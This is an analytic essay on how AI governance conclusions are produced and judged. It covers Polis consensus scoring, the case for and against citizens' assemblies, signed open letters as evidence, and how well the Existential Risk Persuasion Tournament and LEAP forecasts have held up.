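In an ordinary vote, the first statement beats the second by 76% to 70%. Polis scores the second far higher, at 0.49 to 0.18, because the smaller group mostly rejects the first. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* says the scoring is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority", and notes that one small group united against a statement can keep its score low even if everyone else supports it. For the first statement, one extra supporter in the small group would raise the score 18 times as much as one extra supporter in the large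 group. Whether the 200 people in the small group should have that much influence is a question of fairness, and choosing the formula settles it before anyone votes.

In the last two rows, both statements have 400 supporters, but the one that three-quarters of the large group reject scores 0.25, while the one supported by the same share of each group scores 0.16. This happens because, for a given number of supporters, the product is highest when the same *number* come from each group, and 200 people are all of the small group but only a quarter of the large one. Blair and colleagues demonstrate this strange effect with a similar example.

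Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lower of the two percentages, which reverses the order of those two statements. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) acknowledges the weakness of that method: the least agreeable group alone determines the result, however small it is. Blair and colleagues object more generally that both platforms rely on a single way of dividing people into groups. A population that splits one way over jobs may split differently over privacy. One of their alternatives gives a statement a higher score the more its supporters disagree with one another about everything else. In their tests, the new scores were also much less sensitive to missing votes than those produced by Polis's method.

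So the same votes can yield different "common ground" depending on a formula that few participants will have heard of. Polis can still be useful, since a statement with 70% support in every group would do well on any of these measures. But whoever reports that a statement unites a divided public should also report the support in each group, so readers can judge for themselves.

### Are citizens likely to be right?

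The simplest argument for asking citizens is that they know their own interests. A woman who lost her benefits because of a faulty fraud-detection program can tell its developers about effects that never appear in their test data. Steingrüber and Baum compare democratic ways of choosing an AI system's values with *epistocratic* ones, in which experts choose. They find it plausible that experts' biases would disadvantage some groups. Members of those groups would probably not disadvantage themselves. But defenders of democracy need to say whether they mean that people usually do better when they have a say or that they would in a particular case. The second claim is easier to support, but defenders have to support it separately for each case. Opponents can also point to cases where voters seem to have acted against their own interests, such as Brexit, one of Steingrüber and Baum's examples.

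Even if the argument is sound, it covers only part of the subject. Residents know better than any engineer what a week without electricity would do to them, but that knowledge doesn't help them estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack on the grid is.

A second argument is that diverse groups reason well. Its best-known advocate is Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* treats her work on combining sortition with deliberation as part of the dominant approach to AI and democracy. Landemore builds on a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the individually best ones. People who think alike get stuck at the same point, and someone with a different outlook can carry on from there. In a discussion of diagnostic software, a statistician might check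 the error rate, a night nurse might point out that nobody is free to answer the alerts, and a patient might ask who would explain a wrong diagnosis.

For this to work, members must recognise a better idea when they hear one. That is a reasonable assumption for the problem of the night nurse, but much less so for deciding whether a 1% risk of catastrophe is tolerable, where people may disagree about what would count as an improvement. The members also need some competence to begin with. When forecasts are averaged, the group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts, so diversity can make up for some lack of competence. Citizens with an average squared error of 0.25 and a spread of 0.15 would have a group error of 0.10, but experts with an average of 0.10 and a spread of only 0.02 would still do better, at 0.08. An organiser who wants diversity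 can also get a lot of it by choosing experts from different fields.

Condorcet's jury theorem offers a third argument. With three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. A majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time.

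Deliberation weakens the independence that the theorem requires, because members of an assembly hear the same speakers and read the same briefing. Suppose the briefing is misleading on a quarter of questions, and each member has only a 30% chance of being right on those. On the rest it is helpful, and each has a 70% chance. Each member is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 is right only about 75% of the time, instead of 98%, because nearly every majority is wrong on the misleading questions. Adding another thousand members wouldn't help. Good briefing can more than make up for this by improving everyone's judgement, but the improvement then comes from the quality of the briefing rather than the number of members, which is what the theorem relies on.

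Steingrüber and Baum note that a version of the theorem holds under weaker assumptions. Their point that the theorem also applies to experts still holds. An assembly of 41 people who are each right 60% of the time gets the answer right about 90% of the time, and so do five experts who are each right 75% of the time. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and many people want democratic control of AI's values precisely because they doubt that correct values exist or that anyone can identify them.

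Together, these objections limit where the theorem applies. When there is clearly a fact to find, such as whether a safety test is reliable, experts are probably more competent than citizens, and when experts have no such advantage, there may be no fact to find. The best remaining case for the theorem is a question such as which of two policies most residents could live with. Residents are well informed about that, and it has an answer even if moral questions don't.

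### Are people entitled to a say?

Supporters of deliberation can argue that some decisions wrong people who had no part in making them, even if citizens judge no better than experts. In the version of this argument that Steingrüber and Baum find most promising, the wrong is coercion. For example, an AI assistant might refuse to buy meat for its owner because its developers think that eating meat is wrong. The assistant would prevent the purchase without ordering the owner to give up meat. If this is coercion, the people who chose the assistant's values are responsible for it.

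Steingrüber and Baum set out four things that this argument has to establish.

1. *AI systems' values can coerce users.* This depends on the alternatives. An owner who can easily switch to another assistant, or walk to the butcher, is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. It would be different if almost all shopping went through that one assistant.

2. *The coercion would be unjustified.* Developers can't justify it by proving that their values are correct. But if everyone is so uncertain about ethics, why be certain that coercion is wrong? Democrats can reply that people are surer of some moral claims than of others. There may also be other ways to justify a choice of values. One is to weigh each moral view by how likely it is to be true. If a 70% likely view rates the refusal to buy meat at −10, and a 30% likely view rates it at +20, the weighted total is −7 + 6 = −1,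 so the assistant should buy the meat.

3. *A democratic process would justify it.* Any such process has rules, for instance that every vote counts equally, and those rules need a justification of their own, which some people may reasonably reject. People who disagree deeply may also agree only on principles too thin to guide an AI system. Somebody then has to fill in the rest, and the original problem returns.

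4. *Experts could not avoid the coercion.* They might manage it by making sure that people can always choose among AI systems with different values.

Steingrüber and Baum themselves say that none of these points defeats the argument. They conclude that experts and citizens may each be insufficient alone, and lean towards a mixture of the two with safeguards against AI monopolies.

Whether people have alternatives seems to me the most important consideration. Someone who dislikes one chatbot's manners can use another, but people exposed to a pandemic have no such choice. A company that accepts a 1% chance of disaster accepts it on behalf of people who have never used its products. The case for giving those people a say is therefore stronger for decisions about catastrophic risk than for most of the choices that alignment assemblies have considered. It is less clear that an assembly gives them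 a say, since only the 40 or so people who take part get to deliberate. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has made this a central objection to assemblies.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that people affected by AI systems should have a voice that decision-makers take seriously, even if the resulting systems work no better. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea that people suffer *domination* when others can set the conditions of their lives and they have no corresponding influence. For example, search engines and social media feeds shape what millions of people see, and civil servants in the Netherlands have introduced algorithms that affect citizens without involving them in the decision.

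Wielinga and Buijsman also appeal to experiments on what people consider fair. In one, groups could discuss an algorithm's division of goods and change it. People rated the process as fairer when they had this power, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that the participants may have realised that the division was already good. In any case, the ratings measure perceived legitimacy, and people can feel included by a process that ignores them. The argument from domination supports their conclusion better because it concerns people's actual influence.

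### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. His first of five objections is that AI doesn't need separate democratic legitimation. As Wielinga and Buijsman explain his view, AI is always part of some institution, such as a police force or an employer, which already has the power and effects that require legitimation. They reply that a social media network could not exist without its algorithms, so there is no separate institution to hold responsible for their effects.

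His second objection is that public participation is redundant because parliaments, regulators and courts already exist. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many questions open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text wouldn't mean that voters had decided that companies may replace their translators with AI. This is true, but almost any law about any industry leaves similar gaps, and nobody proposes a citizens' assembly for each one.

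Participation also takes time and money, and Himmelreich argues that this leads to injustice, since the most marginalised people have the least of both. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to focus on how organisations govern AI, because this demands less unpaid expertise than designing it. They accept that some people, such as those too ill to work, may still be unable to take part, and that someone will have to represent their interests in another way. A well-run assembly with quotas, pay and childcare meets this objection better than an open website, where people with spare evenings will probably dominate.

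Himmelreich's fourth charge is that the drive for participation is morally short-sighted, because it overlooks some moral problems and creates others. Finally, he argues that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it. If hiring software discriminates against women, a public consultation won't necessarily fix it. Wielinga and Buijsman, whose main argument isn't about results, expect that a process that gave the affected groups real influence would help, but they allow that there may be better ways to deal with discrimination.

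Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common arguments against democratizing AI are misconceptions, though they accept that democratization may have real drawbacks.

Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of adding more participation or leaving AI to companies and experts. He writes that the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how". An assembly that advises a parliament is compatible with much of this. His point about redundancy is strong in a country with a working legislature and a competent regulator, but weakest for risks that cross borders, because no elected body represents everyone an American or Chinese model might harm.

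### Two proposals from 2026

Two essays in the magazine *Noema* propose ways to fill that gap. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) calls for a global consultation in three tiers. Landemore would prefer a worldwide in-person process ending in a global citizens' assembly, which *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had advocated. But she doubts that there is time, so her proposal starts with whatever is fastest.

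In the first tier, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Within months, the models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI that shows where regions disagree. In the second tier, people would deliberate with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, likens this to Engaged California, a state-run platform on which residents are discussing AI and work. The third tier would be citizens' assemblies in every country, ideally with referendums, and a final global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

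Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the first tier. The people who answer might be unrepresentative, which would limit the draft's legitimacy. The models would not edit the draft neutrally either. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and in some cases they were more secular or more individualist than any society. She would have several models debate the draft and record their disagreements, although a few companies would still control all of the models. She also points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions.

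That comparison shows that a text can gain legitimacy after a bad start, but it doesn't make the first draft legitimate. The first tier is also closer to a huge opinion poll than to deliberation, since respondents hear no evidence and never meet anyone who disagrees with them. Landemore relies on the other two tiers to address this, so her case depends heavily on their taking place. A company that already had a "global constitution" to show might delay paying for them. She compares the constitution's intended force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke but no court can enforce. As she says, its signatories often violate it.

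The second essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), is by Landemore and Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve at a slower pace, and Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that such agreement doesn't stop the race, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other would take advantage. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, had already made a case for a global assembly as a counterweight to national rivalry. Landemore and Tang add an argument from game theory.

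They compare the race to a *stag hunt*. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, the prize they all want most, but if one of them leaves to chase a hare, the others go hungry. Suppose a laboratory values a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will slow down, then slowing down is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average, which is less than 3, so it races. If its confidence rises to 80% and its values stay the same, slowing down is worth 3.2, so it slows down.

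Landemore and Tang conclude that the racers need assurance more than force. Assurance requires verification and a witness every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, but the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, which will do little to reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

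Members chosen by lot couldn't detect a secret training run, so they would have to rely on technical inspectors. They could add impartiality, since they wouldn't own shares in a laboratory or have careers in a ministry. This role differs from making recommendations, and arguments about the wisdom of crowds do little to support it. It would depend on whether officials in Washington and Beijing trusted the people who ran the lottery and chose the inspectors.

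It would also depend on the race being a stag hunt. If racing were instead worth 5 against a rival who slows down and 1 against a rival who also races, it would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness alone would change nothing. Landemore and Tang think that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. According to Hendrix, President Trump said in September that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins". If he meant it, his government would need penalties for cheating as well as a witness, but Landemore and Tang hoped to manage without coercion.

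## The case that process mostly adds persuasion

A global citizens' assembly could reassure Washington and Beijing only if both found it credible, and an organisation can gain credibility without deserving it. Sceptics think this happens routinely. They think the rounds of a Delphi study or the lottery that selects a citizens' panel mostly make a sponsor's conclusions easier to believe, and do little to make them truer or fairer. Much of their case comes from historians and sociologists who studied how experts win trust long before AI risk became a public issue.

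### Expert reports as theatre

The sociologist Erving Goffman described social life as a performance, with a front stage that other people see and a backstage where the performers prepare. In *Science on Stage*, Hilgartner (2000) used this idea to compare three reports on diet and health from the US National Academy of Sciences. One was very influential, another was largely discredited, and the academy cancelled the third before publication.

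An academy committee argues in private and then publishes a report in a single voice. As Hilgartner explains in *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts* (2000), the confidentiality rules conceal details that might spoil the appearance of unity. The academy publishes descriptions of its private work, but they show disinterested people following impersonal procedures. Critics try to undermine this image by stressing uncertainty, finding experts who disagree or using leaks from insiders.

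Delphi organisers hide less disagreement, because they usually report the spread of answers. But readers rarely learn who drafted the questions, which ones the organisers dropped, or who declined to take part.

Hilgartner's study only partly supports the sceptics. He thinks some staging is unavoidable, since letting outsiders watch the meetings may just move the sensitive conversations elsewhere, and he doesn't argue that staged advice is wrong. The same prestigious academy was behind all three reports, yet their outcomes differed widely, so an impressive process evidently doesn't guarantee belief.

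### Why numbers persuade

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that people turn to numbers when outsiders don't trust their judgement, and that this is why public officials rely so heavily on them. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The US Army Corps of Engineers developed elaborate rules for weighing the costs and benefits of its dams largely because railways, power companies and rival agencies kept challenging its projects. Victorian actuaries, whose position was more secure, told Parliament that no fixed formula could replace their judgement.

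AI risk fits this description well. The field is young, its worst predictions concern events that nobody has seen, and its researchers want action from officials who have no particular reason to trust them. An exact figure makes a guess look like a measurement. Suppose a panel's average answer is 12.4%, and the middle half of its answers run from 2% to 30%. The decimal place comes from the arithmetic, not from anything the panel knows, but headline writers will probably keep it and drop the range.

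A detailed story can have the same effect. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a race to superintelligence month by month. Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* quotes Saffron Huang's complaint that *AI 2027*'s researchers made a big deal of their forecasting credentials and wrapped their research in "very specific narrative", creating an illusion for people who hadn't thought much about AI. Detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. If each of ten steps in a scenario has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance of happening.

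On the other hand, people who give figures can be held to account. Over many forecasts, anyone can check whether events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time, which is impossible with warnings that a risk is "serious".

### How the AI safety field built its standing

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to related thinking about the far future and human extinction. They examine how web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions sustain the community.

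These activities reinforce one another. A student might discover AI safety on a forum, follow the forum's career advice into an AI company, and then write research for the same readers. Money also reinforces these activities. In 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI or influenced a panel of superforecasters. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that payment now seemed very unlikely.

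Ahmed recalled in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors took Future Fund money as an ordinary grant, without asking what ideological project it served. Ahmed also described forum posts that advised people to play down their links to effective altruism. If people hide those links, a reader may mistake a forecast, a research paper and a policy brief from the same circle for independent sources.

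The same problem affects large panels. If *n* experts have errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is about as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, a panel of 50 is equivalent to about 4.6 independent experts and a panel of 272 to about 4.9. At that correlation, even a much larger panel could not exceed five. Nobody knows the correlation between AI experts' errors, but "272 experts" in a headline may suggest far more independent evidence than the panel can supply.

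None of this shows that the community is wrong. Every field has funders and reading lists, and where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, points out that the community's members come from many countries and disciplines, and include AI developers who would lose from heavy regulation. This is a good answer to the charge of self-interest, but weaker evidence that members reached their views independently, since a lawyer in Tokyo and an engineer in California may have learned about the risk from the same few books.

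The community has also paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, held a contest for considerations that might change its views on AI. The contest received 135 entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the write-up of the institute's existential risk tournament, citing an interest in challenges to the worldview behind Open Philanthropy's own grants.

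### Citizens on the middle rungs

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, knew of many committees on which poor residents could discuss the redevelopment of their neighbourhoods but not change it. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks such arrangements on eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win residents over or adjust their attitudes. Arnstein calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because residents may hear and be heard while the officials still decide. Residents have real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

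An assembly that advises a government belongs on one of the tokenism rungs of Arnstein's ladder, however good its briefings are. A lottery and trained facilitators may improve the advice, but they don't oblige anyone to respond to it. The same is true of consultations by AI companies. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on one in 2023, complains that little came of it. Still, a higher rung isn't always better. Arnstein was writing about people who wanted control over their own neighbourhoods, whereas 40 randomly chosen people with binding power over AI would be making decisions for millions who never chose them.

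Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) applied this complaint to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations use people's involvement to make a system look more ethical or democratic than it is. They note that people already take part in machine learning constantly, for example by labelling training images, usually with no say in what the model is for.

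A jury in Brussels shows how this can happen even when the organisers mean well. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026, *Deliberating the algorithmic future*) asked residents to consider an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during shortages. Afterwards, they asked whether their own method had been "transformative or affirmative". The organisers found 100 potential jurors through online and street campaigns and drew 20 by stratified lottery. Fourteen came to the first eight-hour session, 12 to the second and nine to the last.

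Before the jury met, the researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all. They thought the question was legitimate, but their project was about AI. One juror complained that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary". The expert witnesses were a computer scientist and a legal scholar, and nobody from the local energy-sharing groups gave evidence. The jury produced seven principles, including that the system must collect as little data as possible and be open to audit. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list resembled those experts usually write and differed only in where it came from.

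A sponsor could benefit from attributing a cliché such as "our system will respect privacy" to the public, because "the people of Brussels asked for privacy" sounds like a mandate. The researchers did publish all these failings themselves, and the jurors weren't docile. When they had to choose which of two fictional households should keep its electricity, their discussion suggested that some dilemmas might be too complex for an AI system to resolve. But whoever sets the question can still rule out the most awkward answer. The dispute over the AI Impacts surveys of researchers shows that experts face the same problem.

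### What a signature shows

A signed statement gives a conclusion the authority of its many signatories without any scoring or organised deliberation. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

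The organisers said openly that they wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the risk seriously, so that others would feel able to say so too. An announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the subject further into the "overton window", the range of views that people can respectably voice. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

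A signature shows that a person was willing to endorse a text publicly. That gave readers who thought only cranks worried about extinction good reason to reconsider. But a signature doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is, since people who put it at 1% and at 50% could both sign. It also doesn't show what the signatory would do about the risk, or how many of their colleagues agree. Two hundred signatures could come from a field where 90% of people agree or from one where 5% do.

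Signatories may not agree with the text they sign. Earlier in 2023, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 of its early signatories and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and most wanted to draw attention to the speed of AI development. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read it all. The sample is small and self-selected, and a one-sentence statement leaves less to disagree with, but a signature is still weak evidence that someone believes every claim in the text.

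"We Must Act Now", which economists organised in July 2026, was also short. Its signatories agreed that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. They concluded that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must" act to understand the change and steer AI towards complementing people. The headline of the organisers' press release (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026) began with the sixteen Nobel laureates who had signed.

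According to the press release, more than 200 "economists and AI researchers" had signed. In *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) described the whole group as "over 200 economists", whereas SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026) reported that economists made up more than half of the signatories. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the total was approaching 2,000 within days, and attributed the broad agreement to a "tight and vague" text.

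Calling the July statement a consensus among economists would hide their disagreement about jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes a report that, a month earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth. All 16 could have signed the statement without changing their answers. The word "consensus" is ambiguous in other processes too. In a Delphi study it may mean only that three-quarters of the answers fell within a range the organisers chose, and in an assembly it may mean a compromise that nobody much likes.

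The July statement's list of signatories also doesn't show serious disagreements about policy. Smith (2026), in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, quotes the laureate Daron Acemoglu, who felt unable to sign the first version and helped revise it. Smith suspects that the words about steering AI were included to get Acemoglu to sign, though Acemoglu doesn't say which words changed. Smith refused to sign because readers would later associate the signatories with whatever policies the organisers proposed. McAfee (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, accepted the first sentence but rewrote the ending to call for a quick response to AI's effects instead of an attempt to steer it.

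### Why outward signs can still be good evidence

Readers who ignore process won't necessarily judge any better. Those who can't assess the evidence about AI will probably rely on fame, confidence or party loyalty instead. *Science as performance* (2010), a blog post that discusses Hilgartner, points to the same problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates argues that only a genuine doctor can recognise another.

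The philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) sets out five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree:

- how well each expert argues and answers objections
- how many other experts agree
- what people who can judge expertise, such as those who award qualifications, think of each expert
- what interests or biases each expert has
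- how often each expert has been right before

Goldman argues that a view doesn't always gain support from having more believers. If a guru's followers would believe whatever the guru told them, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. He gives more weight to track records, because people can often check a prediction that they could never have made. For example, someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day.

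Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can find out who has relevant training, who has a conflict of interest, and who keeps repeating a claim after others have refuted it. They can then see whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson's example is global warming, where a lay person can reach a sound view without following a climate model.

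This is the best reply to the sceptics, because it explains how relying on process can be rational. It works less well for AI catastrophes than for the climate, where scientists have decades of measurements and a large reviewed literature. It also depends on choosing the right signs of reliability. Experts' reputations among their colleagues didn't predict their accuracy in the panels that Colson and Cooke discuss, so a list of distinguished names isn't much help. A sign is most useful when an unreliable process is unlikely to produce it. Recent accuracy is therefore a better sign than a panel of 300 experts, because it is much harder to achieve.

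### Four questions to ask

A result is poor evidence if the process could not have produced one that its sponsor disliked. A signed statement, for example, doesn't show the people who disagree. Suppose organisers have a 95% chance of collecting 200 signatures if most economists agree with them, and an 80% chance if only a tenth do. A reader who thought these two situations equally likely should, after seeing the 200 signatures, raise their confidence that most economists agree from 50% to only 54%. For a panel or jury, a reader can check whether the questions allowed the unwelcome answer and whether the sponsor promised to publish the result before knowing what it was. The Brussels jury does badly on this test because its facilitators steered jurors away from rejecting AI.

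Readers can check whether a process has a track record. For forecasts, this means scores on earlier questions, preferably about AI. Nobody can score an assembly's values this way, but readers can check whether the organisers' earlier briefings proved accurate and whether measures recommended by their assemblies worked.

Readers need organisers to publish their methods and the dissent, including the exact questions, the funders, the number of people who declined to take part, and the full range of answers. The Brussels organisers do this well, since outsiders know about the empty chairs and the instructions to facilitators only because the organisers reported them. Readers of the July statement had to learn about the arguments over its wording from Acemoglu and from people who refused to sign.

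*Did anyone promise to respond to the conclusions?* A useful promise names the body that will reply, sets a date and commits that body to giving reasons for anything it rejects. This matters most for citizens' panels, because they claim to give people a say, whereas a forecast can be accurate even if everyone ignores it.

A conclusion can fail all four tests and still be true. Reducing the risk of extinction from AI might deserve to be a global priority regardless of who signed the 2023 statement, but anyone who wants to know has to look at the arguments. Organisers can also learn to pass the tests superficially, by printing one mild dissent or promising a reply that only offers thanks, so it is worth reading the dissent and the reply.

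## How accurate forecasts and scenarios about AI have been

People who predicted over the past decade what would happen in AI by specific dates now have a track record that anyone can check. Most of the predictions that have come due concern what AI systems can do, such as passing a test or proving a theorem, and hardly any concern harm. A panel that misjudged every test score could still be right about the chance of a catastrophe, but it would have got one of the main inputs to that estimate wrong.

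### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the largest forecasting tournament yet on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages in four months. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores in the next few years to human extinction by 2100. Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

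By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. On four of them, AI systems did much better than most participants had expected. Three were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave these outcomes, which determines the Brier scores.

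| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | **0.82** | **0.58** |

These scores treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event that happened. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

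One terrible score proves little, and these four are less damning than they would be if the questions were unrelated. All four depended on how quickly language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong. It is fairer to count them as one large mistake.

The experts made a smaller mistake about AI than the superforecasters did, but this may be because specialists are optimistic about their own technology, not because they understood AI better. Climate experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were further off. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters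 and 0.60 million from experts.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. The two groups were also far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of a ranking to the bottom 3%.

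Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians were probably a little better than predicting no change, but they didn't beat extending the trend.

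So the case for averaging forecasts holds up, although averaging could do very little about the Olympiad forecasts, because almost all of them were wrong in the same direction. Given this result, the organisers of any panel that forecasts something with past data, such as spending on AI or the number of security incidents, should show that the panel is more accurate than a straight line extended from that data.

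### Accuracy and views on extinction

In the tournament's original report, AI experts and superforecasters gave very different answers to the question that attracted the most attention. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Readers who wanted to know which group to believe hoped the short-run questions would help.

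So far, the Forecasting Research Institute has found almost no correlation between accuracy on those 38 questions and views on long-run risk. Sceptics therefore can't dismiss the experts' 3% by saying that better forecasters give lower numbers, and worried experts can't say that the superforecasters' misses on AI have discredited their 0.38%. However, 38 questions are a rather noisy test of skill, and the noise could hide a real correlation. If the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.4, and half the variation in measured accuracy were luck, the researchers would expect to measure a correlation of only 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28.

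More questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which is an unusual test but does specify who decides. Superforecasters gave that outcome a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Unlike a one-time tournament, the institute's next project questions the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP, who answer five or six questions about AI every month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and policy researchers, and the results give each of these groups equal weight. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

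Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. They must give reasons as well as numbers and can win prizes for accuracy. The scoring rules reward honest answers, as the Brier score does.

LEAP surveys experts repeatedly, as a Delphi does, but its main purpose is to track their opinions, and the organisers don't try to move them towards consensus. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A headline that gives only the median leaves out both, and therefore most of the information the panel provides.

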